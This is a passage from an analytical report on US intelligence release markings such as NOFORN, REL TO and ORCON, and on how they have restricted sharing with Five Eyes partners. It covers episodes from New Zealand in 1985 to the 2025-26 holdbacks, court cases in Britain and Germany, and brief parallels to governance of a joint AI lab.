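A group code doesn't change the result. If the first paragraph were marked "REL TO USA, FVEY", the author would expand FVEY into its member countries and compare the lists as before.

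Mixing types of marking can have less obvious effects. If the author adds a RELIDO paragraph to the original report, the whole report becomes NOFORN, because nobody has yet decided to release the new paragraph to Britain. If the new paragraph is DISPLAY ONLY for Britain, the whole report becomes DISPLAY ONLY for Britain. British officials could keep the first three paragraphs as a separate document, but they may view the fourth only without keeping it.

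In mathematical terms, the release set of a document is the intersection of the release sets of its portions:

> R(document) = R(portion 1) ∩ R(portion 2) ∩ … ∩ R(portion n)

Adding a portion can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so long reports tend to have fewer foreign readers than short ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of ten paragraphs has a 90 per cent chance of being releasable to Canada and that these chances are independent. The chance that Canada could receive the whole report would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Paragraphs on the same subject probably have similar lists, so the real figure would be higher.

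The restrictions also pass from one document to the next, because a writer who reuses a marked passage has to copy its release marking. One sentence from one report can therefore make a summary of twenty reports NOFORN. The writer can avoid this by leaving the sentence out, if the summary still makes sense without it.

A document sometimes needs more protection than any of its portions. Three unclassified facts about a factory might together reveal what it makes. ODNI calls this classification by compilation and requires the writer to explain when the combination is sensitive and when it is not. Software that compared only the labels on the three facts would miss this.

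### Labels that software can read

ODNI has a standard data format for these labels, so that computer systems can exchange them along with the text. The *JSON Information Security Marking Standard* defines how to write the labels in JSON, a text format that web services often use to exchange data. It follows the Department of Defense's marking rules and has separate fields for the secrecy level, the government responsible for the label, the distribution controls and the countries concerned.

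A label in this format can cover a whole file or a single item in it, just as a marking on paper can cover a single paragraph. If a file has an item called "description", a second item called "descriptionIsm" can hold the label for that description alone.

A program can use the labels to decide what to show a reader. Suppose a Canadian analyst with a Secret clearance asks for the ship report. The program compares the analyst's nationality and clearance with the banner. Canada isn't on the list, and the report is Top Secret, so the program blocks the full document. It can then check each paragraph and show the first two. A British analyst with the same clearance would also see only the first two, but only because the third is Top Secret, since Britain is on every list. If a label also included a control such as TK, the program would have to check the reader's access to that as well.

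Software can also enforce the format of labels. ODNI gives agencies up to a year to update their systems for each change to the manual. After that, systems that distribute information must reject anything with an incorrect label, unless the agency has a waiver. Keeping the lists of valid labels up to date takes some effort. The JSON standard still includes ENDSEAL, a control system that ODNI removed from its 2016 manual.

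A correctly formatted label can still be wrong. If someone types "AUT" (Austria) instead of "AUS" (Australia) in a list of permitted countries, a program that reads the list will give Austrians access. The *JSON Information Security Marking Standard* leaves it to the owners of the data to mark it properly, and to whoever holds the data to protect it.

ORCON is harder to automate than REL TO. A program can block forwarding until the originator replies, but it cannot determine whether the originator should agree. It also can do little about a reader who repeats the information by phone or types it into a new file without a label.

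### Challenging a label

An official who holds a report and believes its marking is wrong can challenge it. ODNI expects officials to do so in good faith and wants them to settle the matter at the lowest possible level. In an easy case, the official could just phone the author.

The formal route depends on the complaint. A challenge to the secrecy level follows the procedures in Executive Order 13526, while a challenge to a control marking such as NOFORN follows separate guidance from January 2012. ODNI also has an appeal for people who object to the release decision. A holder can challenge a marking that is wrong, such as a NOFORN that an analyst typed out of habit on a paragraph an official had cleared for Canada. If the originator deliberately kept the paragraph from Canada, the marking is right, and anyone who disagrees has to appeal the decision.

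When two American agencies can't resolve a dispute, officials who work for the Director of National Intelligence can help settle it. In urgent cases, the head of an agency can make an emergency release decision under separate criteria.

The weakness of these procedures is that they depend on someone who already has the report. If a label excludes Canada, Canada needs an American official who knows about the paragraph, thinks Canada should have it and is willing to spend time on the request. Because ODNI justifies wider release by its benefit to the United States, it is hard to make the case for releasing a paragraph that would help only Canada.

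### Tearlines and the partners' own labels

The originator can often avoid a dispute by writing a second, less sensitive version for wider release. Officials call this version a tearline, after reports that had a line across the page. The full account was above the line, and a recipient could tear off the part below it and pass it on.

Suppose the third paragraph of the ship report names the buyer and says that an employee of the shipping company copied the contract. A tearline labeled "S//REL TO USA, FVEY" could state only that the named company had probably bought the cargo. All five countries could then watch for the buyer, and the employee would be safer.

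Readers of a tearline don't see the evidence, so they can't judge whether the claim is reliable. If four partners each receive the same sentence, they may mistake a single source for independent confirmation. A tearline can still expose that source if very few people could have known the fact. Writing a tearline also takes time, which an agency may not have during a crisis.

Australia's counterpart to "UK Eyes Only" is AUSTEO, short for "Australian Eyes Only". It keeps information from Americans just as NOFORN keeps it from Australians, so an American agency that works closely with an Australian one should expect gaps in what it receives.

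American writers identify the source of material that partners share. A paragraph of Secret British information starts with "//GBR S", and the banner of an American report that uses it includes "FGI GBR" (FGI stands for foreign government information). If the source country's identity is sensitive, the writer can use "FGI" without naming the country. ODNI has another label, JOINT, for information that the United States owns or produces together with other countries. Members of a joint AI lab would often own or produce information together in the same way.

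## When the United States holds back from its closest partners

An American agency can leave one Five Eyes country off a REL TO list, or exclude all four partners with NOFORN, and the marking rules don't require it to tell the countries it excludes. Agencies have sometimes done this because of a political quarrel, and sometimes because a busy analyst chose NOFORN as the quickest safe option.

### New Zealand after the 1985 port ban

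New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, closed the country's ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy never confirmed or denied that a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so in practice the ban covered its whole fleet. Early in 1985 the United States tested the ban with the destroyer USS Buchanan, and New Zealand turned the ship away.

Accounts differ on how much cooperation the United States then ended. According to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*, the United States ended all joint naval exercises and intelligence sharing with New Zealand. Te Ara's *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in the country's official encyclopedia, reports that the United States officially suspended security cooperation, but that the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, kept working in the Five Eyes signals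 network.

Te Ara's version is more plausible. The GCSB opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989, four years after sharing had supposedly ended. A commentary published by Scoop describes New Zealand's access to Five Eyes intelligence in the years before 2009 as seemingly disproportionate, and reports that the country had primary responsibility for collecting signals intelligence in Fiji. If that is right, the Americans would have lost their coverage of part of the Pacific in a complete break. It is unclear which kinds of American reports New Zealand stopped receiving.

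The United States reduced New Zealand's access to intelligence because it objected to a New Zealand defence policy, not because it doubted that New Zealand could keep secrets. Restricting intelligence was one of several ways it showed its objection.

New Zealand seems to have become more dependent on Australia as a result. According to a leaked 2007 American cable quoted by HuffPost, Prime Minister Helen Clark realised after a coup in Fiji that her country relied too much on Australian intelligence. This is an American diplomat's account of her view, and a country of New Zealand's size might have relied on Australia anyway.

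The National Bureau of Asian Research traces the easing of the quarrel to the early 2000s, when New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan and military engineers to Iraq. The United States fully restored the intelligence relationship on 29 August 2009, about 24 years after the break, according to a cable written for Secretary of State Hillary Clinton the following January. Military ties took longer to recover, and the first sign of nearly normal relations came in June 2014, when a New Zealand naval ship docked at the American base in Hawaii.

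Both governments kept fairly quiet about the restoration. In October 2009 Clinton told a press conference that the two countries were resuming their intelligence cooperation, but Prime Minister John Key would not comment, according to NBR's *Government silent on leaked cables* (2010). The January cable advised Clinton to raise the restoration with Key privately and to treat it as a "no comment" issue with the media, NZ Herald reported. The cable was closed to foreigners, according to RNZ's *US-NZ intelligence links fully restored last year* (2010), so New Zealanders learned the details of their country's access from a leak. Keith Locke, a Green member of parliament, objected that the public should have known, and suggested in his statement *Wikileaks* that the government had wanted to avoid a backlash.

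### Allied officers inside American offices

The United States can fairly easily keep a report from partner officials who work abroad, but doing so is more awkward when they work alongside Americans. The Five Eyes agencies exchange integrees, officers of one country who work inside another's agency, and an integree at NSA may need American material to do the job.

The Intercept's *What’s the Policy on Sharing NOFORN With Second Party Integrees?* (2018) reproduces guidance that NSA gave its staff in May 2006. The table shows how the rules applied to a British integree.

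| Material | What the integree needed in order to see it |
|---|---|
| Signals intelligence with no release marking | Nothing further |
| Signals intelligence with a REL TO list that includes Britain | Nothing further |
| Signals intelligence marked NOFORN, or with a REL TO list that omits Britain | Approval from the unit that produced it |
| Classified material from another American agency, with no release marking | A sanitised version, approved by a disclosure official |
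| Material from another American agency marked NOFORN, or with a REL TO list that omits Britain | A sanitised version, approved by the originator |

Before approving a release, the originating unit had to consider the sensitivity of the source and the interests of other partners. The integree's supervisor then had to record each release of restricted material and inform NSA's foreign affairs office. The records had to be complete enough for NSA to work out what the integree had seen if there was a later security failure. NSA made the process burdensome on purpose so that staff would not release material lightly. It also hoped that staff, faced with the paperwork, would remember to choose the widest suitable label in the first place.

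Integrees could not take a job that routinely required NOFORN material unless every originator of that material agreed beforehand, and they could not administer NSA's computer systems at all. These rules make sense for an agency worried about spies, since a system administrator can often read files that no one meant to share. But they meant a British officer could work at NSA for years without being eligible for some of its most useful jobs.

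The same kind of restriction interfered with operations in the Iraq war. The Telegraph reported on a conference where American, British and Australian officers discussed the problem. During the invasion, British and Australian air force officers at the allied air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had to leave the room for parts of briefings. They couldn't search the databases themselves, so an American sat beside them, searched for them and told them what they were allowed to know. "You could look over his shoulder but you couldn't touch the keyboard," an American delegate said.

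Some of the material had come from Britain and Australia. Colonel Allen Roby, an American air force intelligence director, admitted on the record that his side had labelled allied contributions secret and then kept them from the allies who supplied them. Major General Tommy Crawford called the policy "damn silly" and said it also affected Canada.

The restrictions poorly matched the sensitivity of the material. According to The Telegraph, the CIA and its British counterpart MI6 freely shared reports from secret sources inside the Iraqi military, whose lives were presumably at risk. The intelligence the Americans held back was mostly aerial imagery, even though they routinely shared such pictures at NATO headquarters. Dutch infantry on the Iraqi-Saudi border twice threatened to withdraw because they could not get images from American drones.

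Nautilus Institute's *SIPRNET* (2007) collects other accounts, including extracts from the journalist Bob Woodward's book *State of Denial*. Woodward describes British pilots who flew American warplanes but could not read parts of the manuals because of NOFORN labels. In another case, British operatives in Iraq gave raw intelligence to an American centre, which combined it with other material into a report that the British could not see. Even if the report also contained American secrets, labels on individual paragraphs would have let Britain read the parts based on its own work.

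The British and Australian prime ministers, Tony Blair and John Howard, complained directly to President George W. Bush. In July 2004 Bush signed a directive that lifted NOFORN for Britain and Australia when they were planning combat operations, training with Americans or fighting terrorism. In Woodward's account, the Pentagon responded by starting to build the two allies a separate version of SIPRNet, its main network for Secret material. The original network held years of unsorted files, and sorting them could have taken years more. In January 2005, a White House official was still arguing with generals about whether "access" in the president's order meant full access.

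Woodward relied on insiders, but Howard confirmed the delay publicly. In October 2006 he told reporters that he had complained to Bush twice and that some American agencies "operate like a law unto themselves". He said his advisers had by then told him the intelligence was flowing.

In May 2006 the State Department warned its embassies that the Pentagon planned to give British, Australian and Canadian users access to everything on SIPRNet that nobody had explicitly protected. The leaked telegram, the U.S. State Department's *Allied Sharing and SIPRNET* (2006), explains that software would block NOFORN documents and search for forbidden words and markings, but might miss some material. Diplomats therefore had to mark as NOFORN anything those three allies should not read directly. The department admitted that this marking would often be stricter than it wanted, because some of the material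 would need to go to other countries.

Under the old arrangement, unmarked telegrams were fairly safe because the allies couldn't log in. Once they could, writers needed a label to keep the allies from reading their telegrams, and only NOFORN worked reliably. The new access did not extend to New Zealand, which the telegram did not include among the closest allies in the war on terror.

A year later, Government Executive's *NSA seeks to open classified network to allies* (2007) still described wider access as an NSA plan that would change how the Pentagon managed the network. Britain and Australia now have special access to SIPRNet, but getting that far took the involvement of two heads of government, a presidential directive and at least two years of argument. Most analysts who want a label changed can't get a head of government to intervene.

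### Why officials default to NOFORN

Supporters of wider sharing have tried to explain in two reports why the problem has lasted. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) draws on interviews with former American intelligence executives and a workshop with senior British and American officials. Sean Corbett was a senior British intelligence officer and James Danoy a senior American one. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) uses more than 35 anonymous interviews with American and allied officials and experts.

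All three blame the incentives of the people who write the labels. Analysts may be punished for wrongly sharing a report, but almost never for wrongly withholding one. The Atlantic Council's *In brief* (2022), a summary of Corbett and Danoy's report, mentions losing a job or security clearance as possible penalties. Writing a version for release also takes time, and managers with deadlines often discourage it.

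Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending a paragraph to Canada gains the United States 10 points but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would lose it 1,000 points. The expected loss is 1 point, so sharing gains the country 9 points on average. But the analyst who has to arrange the release gets none of the benefit, loses an hour and takes a small risk of ruining their career. Marking the paragraph NOFORN is therefore the sensible choice for the analyst, even if everyone agrees that sharing would be better for the country.

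Corbett and Danoy argue that a cautious agency can read ODNI's directive on foreign release as support for NOFORN, because the directive ties sharing to a benefit for the United States. One of their interviewees claimed that the country has no sharing policies, only security policies with exceptions for sharing.

Several agencies may also have to agree. When the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) writes a report based on CIA and NSA sources, it needs permission from both agencies to share the report or even discuss their material with a Five Eyes partner. Corbett and Danoy found that even confirming that the CIA or NSA had already shared something could take weeks. Official guidance calls for an answer to a routine request within seven working days, but an American official told Byman that it could take a day or a month. A long delay would make a warning of an imminent attack useless.

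Byman adds that some reforms after the attacks of 11 September 2001 made this worse. The United States set up more centres where several agencies worked together. An allied officer who had once needed one agency's permission to read something now needed permission from all of them, so the strictest agency in effect decided.

Corbett and Danoy also report that some officials believe a more restrictive label makes a report look more important. Both saw colleagues change releasable reports to NOFORN to give them more credibility. Analytic standards also require analysts to list all the relevant material they considered, so a NOFORN source can make the whole report NOFORN even if the analyst used nothing from it.

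Disclosure officers are supposed to help with release decisions, but in the Department of Defense they are often analysts who do this as a second duty and have little training for it. As of 2022, the department, which contains nine of the 18 American intelligence agencies, had not adopted RELIDO, the label that leaves release decisions to disclosure officials.

Partner officers posted to American agencies also face small humiliations. Byman found that they often work in separate parts of the building. At the Pentagon, allied officers could not escort visitors from their own governments, which led one official to complain, "They don't trust us to go to the bathroom." Another had seen intelligence his service gave the Five Eyes come back marked NOFORN.

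These reports are good evidence of why officials behave as they do, but weaker evidence of how much harm results. Neither estimates what share of NOFORN labels is unnecessary. Byman says the harm can't be measured directly, because no one knows what allies would have done with intelligence they never saw. He also acknowledges that his questions focused on problems and that most of his interviewees valued what they received. Britain, which would benefit from wider release, helped pay for Corbett and Danoy's report.

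### Changing the default

The main remedy in both reports is to make sharing the default. Corbett and Danoy would mark American intelligence releasable to the Five Eyes unless someone could justify NOFORN. Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation already does this with its finished reports. Its analysts need a strong reason and a very senior official's approval to use a narrower label, so an analyst in a hurry will share the report. This seems like the most promising change because it doesn't require busy people to become braver or more generous.

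Corbett and Danoy would remove NOFORN entirely for integrees. They would treat a British officer at DIA as a dual citizen during the posting, with an American's access and legal duties, and would expect Britain to do the same for Americans. Byman would drop NOFORN for nearly everything in these cases. A dual-citizen rule would have solved most of the problems at the air operations centre, but it would not help anyone in London, and integrees would go home knowing many American secrets.

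Byman also proposes automatic release if an agency misses its deadline for answering a request, except for documents with significant extra codewords. For other documents, officials could no longer refuse a request just by leaving it unanswered, as they can now. However, an understaffed office might release something harmful because nobody had read the request in time. Byman suggests starting with low-risk subjects such as climate security, which would let agencies see how often this happens.

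Other ideas would move the decision to someone better placed to make it. Corbett and Danoy propose a central office, staffed by each agency, to prepare releasable versions of sensitive reports. They also want the allies to plan collection together, so that both sides know from the start what they will share. Leaders would accept more of the blame for honest mistakes, and agencies would reserve severe punishment for spies. Almost all of these schemes would require more disclosure officers, which makes them harder to introduce when agencies are cutting staff.

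### Secrets do leak

NOFORN can protect the life of a source, such as a foreign official passing documents to the CIA, because every additional reader increases the chance of exposure. A leak can also make a multibillion-dollar satellite or listening system useless, because the target may change its behaviour once it knows what the Americans can see or hear.

All five countries have had serious security failures. Byman's list includes the Cambridge Five, who spied for the Soviet Union from inside the British government, and Ian George Peacock, a Soviet mole in Australia. Chinese hackers broke into New Zealand government systems in 2021, and many Canadian politicians had connections to Chinese intelligence officers. In the United States, Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes spied from inside the government's own agencies, and Edward Snowden later leaked a mass of documents. Some of those documents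 reportedly came from the other Five Eyes countries, so the partners also have reason to be cautious about the United States.

The threat has also changed. After 2001 the main target was jihadist groups, which had little ability to place spies inside Western agencies. China and Russia are much better at this, so Byman thinks the risk of American secrets reaching an adversary has grown. He still favours wider sharing, because he believes missed opportunities probably do more harm than leaks would.

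Corbett and Danoy argue that an accidental disclosure by a Five Eyes partner would probably do little damage. This is reasonable for a finished report that an editor has checked and stripped of clues about its source. It is less convincing for raw reports, and it doesn't cover a spy who chooses the most harmful documents. NSA's tiresome lists of what each integree had read are more useful then, because investigators could use them to work out within days what the spy might have taken.

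Protecting sources can justify many NOFORN markings, but it doesn't justify withholding a manual from the pilot flying the plane or keeping British intelligence from Britain. When officials put the same label on a spy's identity and a maintenance manual, readers have little idea what needs guarding. One former American official told Byman that the United States no longer knows which of its secrets matter most.

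### The holdbacks of 2025 and 2026

The recent cases are harder to judge because so much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. The best known concerns negotiations to end the war between Russia and Ukraine. CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners* describes a memo dated 20 July 2025 and signed by Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. The order reportedly made all intelligence on the talks NOFORN, apart from information already public, and kept it within the American agencies that had produced it. The order appears to have exempted diplomatic information from outside the intelligence agencies and military information unrelated to the talks.

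Several American intelligence officials described the memo to CBS News anonymously. ODNI neither confirmed nor denied the report and referred questions to the White House, which did not respond. The order's existence is therefore well sourced but unconfirmed.

The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* reports that the government gave no reason for the order. The other four Five Eyes countries belonged to a coalition supporting Ukraine that the United States had not joined, so Washington may have expected them to want a different settlement. But the order also restricted sharing among American agencies, which suggests a more general fear of leaks.

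Former officials disagreed publicly about the United States withholding intelligence from its closest partners. Sam Vinograd, a former homeland security official, warned that partners who felt shut out might withhold intelligence in return or set up channels that excluded the Americans. Ezra Cohen, a former acting head of defence intelligence policy, thought the criticism was overblown. He said that Britain and Australia also keep a lot of material to themselves, and that the United States uses NOFORN whenever its interests differ from theirs.

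Cohen is right that all the partners withhold information, but the reported order was unusual. Normally, the originator considers each item and its source. Under this order, one official chose the label for an entire subject in advance, so an analyst could not release a harmless paragraph about the talks to Canada even if sharing it would help the United States.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief claims that Britain has also held back, announcing limits in 2025 on sharing intelligence about drug cartels because it doubted the legality of American strikes on boats that allegedly carried drugs. The article quotes no British official, so the limits are best treated as reported rather than confirmed. This holdback would differ from the others because Britain's aim would be to avoid helping with an attack it considered unlawful, and it could refuse even if it fully trusted the United States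 to keep the intelligence secret.

In November 2026, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a classified memo limiting military cooperation with Canada, though the newspaper had not seen the memo. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on the record that the guidance did not affect defence intelligence cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon moves to restrict US-Canada defence ties*.

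In the same report, an unnamed official from one of the Five Eyes countries said that Washington had given no formal sign of a change in intelligence sharing with the group, but had shared less over the past year "across a number of platforms", as quoted in Outlook India's *Trump Canada 51st State Threat*. The official gave no figures. Parnell's statement doesn't contradict this claim, because he was talking about one new memo and the official was describing the past year.

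A drop in sharing might not be deliberate. Earlier the same month, The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* carried a Reuters report that intelligence sharing had also slowed inside the American government. Reuters cited eight current and former officials and other people with knowledge of the matter. Two officials said the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with a council of analysts under ODNI, though a CIA spokesperson said the agency participated fully in the council's work. If Washington is producing fewer joint assessments, its partners will probably receive fewer too, even if no one has decided to exclude them.

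### Downgrading a partner without expelling it

In each of these episodes, the United States changed what particular people could read, while the Five Eyes agreement stayed in place and no country left it.

Being able to withhold some intelligence and keep sharing the rest has probably helped the partnership survive. In 1985 the Americans could punish New Zealand without giving up what its listening stations collected, and the other three members didn't have to decide whether to expel it. In 2009 the two governments could restore full sharing without negotiating New Zealand's return to an alliance it had left. The reported order of July 2025 apparently covered only one subject and left the rest of the exchange alone. If members could only choose between sharing everything and ending the agreement, a serious quarrel would be much more likely to end it.

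But a downgraded partner may not notice. Suppose Australia normally receives about 200 American reports a month on some subject, and the number varies at random by about 14 in either direction. If the United States starts withholding 5 per cent, Australia loses 10 reports a month, which is within the usual variation. The total shortfall would take about eight months to reach 80 reports, twice the random variation expected over that period. Even then Australia would know only that the number had fallen. The anonymous official's complaint in November 2026 has this weakness, because a partner can't easily tell whether the United States is withholding reports as a policy or an office is just slow to send them.

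The 1946 UKUSA agreement at least required the United States to tell Britain when it was holding something back, but the markings rules don't require any notice. Later versions of the agreement may still require it, but the current text is secret.

Partners may also respond to quiet holdbacks by quietly withholding intelligence of their own, though this may not work equally well for all of them. Byman cites a 2017 report that the United States supplied 90 per cent of the intelligence Australia received through the Five Eyes. Australia therefore has much more to lose if both sides withhold intelligence, and it might do better to build up its own collection. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend toward greater autonomy among American allies. Greater autonomy means they pay twice for some of the same intelligence, but it reduces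 the harm to them if Washington becomes less willing to share.

The host of a joint AI lab could use labels to give a member only routine findings while that member kept paying its share. Unlike a change of labels, formal expulsion would at least force the members to discuss money and who owns the past work. A single withheld finding could also matter more in a lab, which may produce only a few dozen important ones a year. A member that received 39 of 40 findings could not detect the gap by counting, even if the missing one was the training method behind the lab's best model.

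## Originator control in court: Binyam Mohamed and the German selector lists

A government that accepts a foreign secret promises not to pass it on without the originator's consent, but its courts and parliament are not party to that promise and sometimes seek the secret themselves. In England, Binyam Mohamed's lawyers went to court over American reports about his treatment as a prisoner, and in 2010 the judges published a summary of them. In Germany, a parliamentary inquiry asked for American lists of surveillance targets, and in 2016 the constitutional court let the government withhold them.

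### The seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

Pakistani officials arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in April 2002, and the United States later held him at Guantánamo Bay. By 2008 he faced a possible trial before a military commission, based on confessions he said he had made under torture. Because an officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had questioned him in Pakistan, his lawyers suspected that the British government held documents supporting his account. They asked the High Court in London to order the government to hand over the documents.

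Mohamed's lawyers relied on a rule that came from a patent dispute. According to the explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, Norwich Pharmacal owned the patent on a chemical that unknown importers were bringing into Britain without a licence, and the customs authorities had information that would identify the importers. Under the rule, a court can order anyone who became involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to give the victim the information needed for redress. The lawyers argued that the Americans were the wrongdoers and that the British government was in the same position as the customs authorities.

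On 21 August 2008 the High Court largely agreed. Its judgment included seven short paragraphs summarising American reports on Mohamed's treatment, but the court left them out of the published version. The government later said, in a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (2010), that it had made "sustained and successful efforts" to give his lawyers full access to the material. The remaining dispute was over whether the public could read the seven paragraphs.

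The Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, claimed public interest immunity, asking the court to keep the information secret because disclosing it would harm the public. He argued that publication would breach the "control principle", the British courts' name for originator control, and that the United States would then share less intelligence with Britain. On this argument, publication would be harmful even if the paragraphs contained nothing dangerous, because it would break a promise. The High Court reluctantly accepted this in February 2009. In October it changed its mind and ordered publication, and Miliband appealed.

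The Foreign Secretary lost his appeal. The Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010) records that all three judges upheld the October decision, each giving separate reasons.

The Court of Appeal released the text the same day under the title *Redacted Paragraphs* (2010). It describes interviews that the Americans conducted before 17 May 2002 (misprinted as 2001) under a new strategy designed by an expert interviewer. They continuously deprived Mohamed of sleep, shackled him during interviews and played on his fear of "disappearing" from American custody. They also watched him for signs of self-harm. The High Court had concluded that such treatment, if carried out on Britain's behalf, would have broken undertakings Britain gave in 1972.

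The paragraphs reveal that MI5 had received the reports, and that anyone who read those reports would have understood what was being done to Mohamed. They don't name any officer, informant or place. Keeping the paragraphs secret therefore protected the British recipient's reputation as well as the American originator's.

Lord Judge, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that judges normally defer to ministers on national security. But he held that a court has the final say on whether a claim of public interest immunity is justified, and that it can set the control principle aside. The judges weighed the principle against open justice and the public interest in allegations of official involvement in torture. They also gave a lot of weight to a late 2009 American ruling in another detainee's case, in which Judge Gladys Kessler had publicly described Mohamed's treatment and accepted his account of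 it.

The British government considered the Kessler ruling decisive. *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed judges rule* (Common Dreams, 2010) reports that Miliband told Hillary Clinton the night before the judgment that the court "had strongly supported the control principle" and would have agreed with him if not for the Kessler ruling. This is the losing side's account, but it is plausible because the judges relied heavily on the American disclosure. If it is right, the case is a weak precedent for publishing a secret that the originator's own courts have not already made public.

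Lord Neuberger, one of the other two judges, was also uneasy about the advice behind Miliband's claim. In paragraph 168 of his judgment, he questioned how far a minister could rely on MI5's assurances when some of its officers had not been frank about the Mohamed case. The government's barrister objected to the draft wording, and the dispute continued after the ruling. In a follow-up judgment on 26 February, the Court of Appeal explained that it had not delayed its ruling to settle the dispute because the seven paragraphs "demanded immediate publication".

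### The American reaction and the 2013 Act

The UK government later claimed in a paper that the judgment had damaged intelligence sharing with the United States and therefore Britain's security. It said the Americans had reviewed their sharing arrangements, withheld some material and become more cautious when they thought a British court might disclose what they sent. It added that they would have reacted more strongly if Britain had not promised early on to change the law.

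The government was arguing for that change, so it had a reason to emphasise the damage. Even so, it describes a modest reaction, in which the Americans held back "some material" but kept the relationship going, much as they did in their other quarrels with close partners. It is hard to know how much they would have withheld without the promise of a new law.

Section 17 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013* bars courts from ordering the disclosure of "sensitive information" in claims like Mohamed's, where someone seeks information from a person who became involved in another's wrongdoing. The term covers any information held by, obtained from or relating to an intelligence service. A minister can add other information by certifying that its disclosure would be against the interests of national security or international relations.

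In 2008 a judge could weigh the documents' value to a man facing trial against the harm to intelligence sharing. Parliament has now decided in advance that secrecy takes priority for information from an intelligence service, however serious the wrongdoing. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Justice and Security Bill [HL]* criticised the bill's definition of sensitive information as "very wide". The House of Lords' *Legislative Scrutiny*, a report by a joint committee of both houses, questioned whether the control principle should have absolute protection and sought a more proportionate response.

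Section 17 would have stopped Mohamed's original claim, and without that claim the High Court would have had no reason to write the seven paragraphs. But it would not have settled the argument over publishing them, because it doesn't stop judges from deciding what to publish in their own judgments.

### The German selector lists

Germany is outside the Five Eyes, but its foreign intelligence service, the BND, worked with NSA on signals intelligence. The BND searched data from an internet hub using "selectors", search terms supplied by NSA. In the summer of 2013 the press reported that the joint operation had affected European Union offices and people in Germany with constitutional rights. The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014. To find out what the BND knew about American spying on German targets, the committee asked for the evidence, including the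 selector lists.

The government handed over other evidence but refused to supply the lists without American approval. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the case, the government consulted the United States, which replied that the German parliamentary committee was an "external observer" and that giving it the lists would go beyond the purpose for which the United States had supplied them.

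Two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court in September 2015. The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case without an oral hearing to protect the secrets involved. Its *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) ruled for the government but rejected part of the government's reasoning.

The court first accepted that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists. The government had appointed a trusted expert to examine the lists and write a report, but the court held that this did not satisfy the committee's right. A promise to the United States could not override that right. In German law a treaty generally has the same rank as an ordinary statute, and even the general rules of international law rank below the constitution. Since the right to evidence comes from the constitution, only something else in the constitution could limit it.

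The court found such a limit in the separation of powers, which leaves some tasks to the government. One is protecting the population, and the government relies on foreign intelligence services to do it. Those services cooperate only if they can expect confidentiality. The originator's wishes therefore mattered because ignoring them might harm German security. This is close to Miliband's argument, but it rests on the constitution.

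In assessing how likely that harm was, the judges gave the government considerable latitude, as courts usually do with predictions about foreign policy, and found its fears reasonable. They thought even a temporary drop in cooperation could leave an intolerable gap in security. They also considered American interests, because the government did not have exclusive control over lists that came from NSA.

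The judges also valued the lists less than the committee did. They thought the targets' names were mainly of "general and political interest" and that the committee could do its work without them. The government had already told the committee how the two agencies cooperated, what the selectors contained, how the BND filtered them and how many it had rejected. The judges therefore concluded that there was no "vacuum" in which the cooperation escaped oversight altogether.

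This is the least convincing part of the ruling. The committee was investigating whether the NSA had aimed at German and European targets, and the obvious way to check was to see who was on the lists. A count of rejected selectors shows that the BND caught some improper requests, but not whether it missed others. The committee had to rely on summaries from a government whose own conduct it was investigating.

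The court also limited who could bring such a case. It dismissed the claim by the committee's opposition members because they represented only 120 members of the Bundestag, fewer than the quarter needed to demand an inquiry. The opposition parties could sue only on behalf of the Bundestag as a whole. In a separate decision, the court ruled that the G 10 Commission, which oversees surveillance, could not challenge the government's refusal to give it the same lists. *Streit um NSA-Selektorenlisten* (Verfassungsblog, 2016) finds that decision unconvincing and argues that it weakened institutional control of the government.

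### Does the rule hide misconduct?

In both cases, the consent rule gave the United States a say over evidence about its own conduct. It could object to a British court publishing reports of how Americans had treated a prisoner, and to German politicians checking whether Americans had spied on Germans. An originator has the strongest reason to refuse consent when the information would embarrass it.

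In its discussion of the 1961 British-American security agreement, Privacy International argues that requiring overseers to get a foreign agency's consent can severely weaken their independence, and that the agency will probably refuse anyway. It suggests an explicit exception that would let oversight bodies in both countries review shared information.

If a rule like the 1961 one had applied to both cases, and had been read literally as a ban on telling a third government, the results would have been nearly the opposite. Publishing the seven paragraphs gave them to every government, while showing the selector lists to a German committee behind closed doors would not have given them to any third government. But the 1961 agreement also limits how the recipient may use the information, and the Americans made a similar argument about purpose in the German case. An exception for overseers would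 therefore need to permit using the information to check for misconduct.

Defenders of the rule reply that without it there would be nothing to oversee. MI5 had reports on Mohamed's treatment because the Americans trusted it to keep them secret. If they had expected a British court to publish a summary, they might have sent MI5 a vaguer account or nothing at all, and Mohamed's lawyers would have had less to ask for. Privacy International itself accepts that the rule can protect people by keeping information from agencies that would misuse it. Its example is Maher Arar. Canada supplied inaccurate intelligence about him to the United States, which then detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. The example is slightly awkward because Canada was the originator, and a ban on passing the information on would not have stopped it from telling the Americans. The limit on how a recipient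 may use information seems more relevant.

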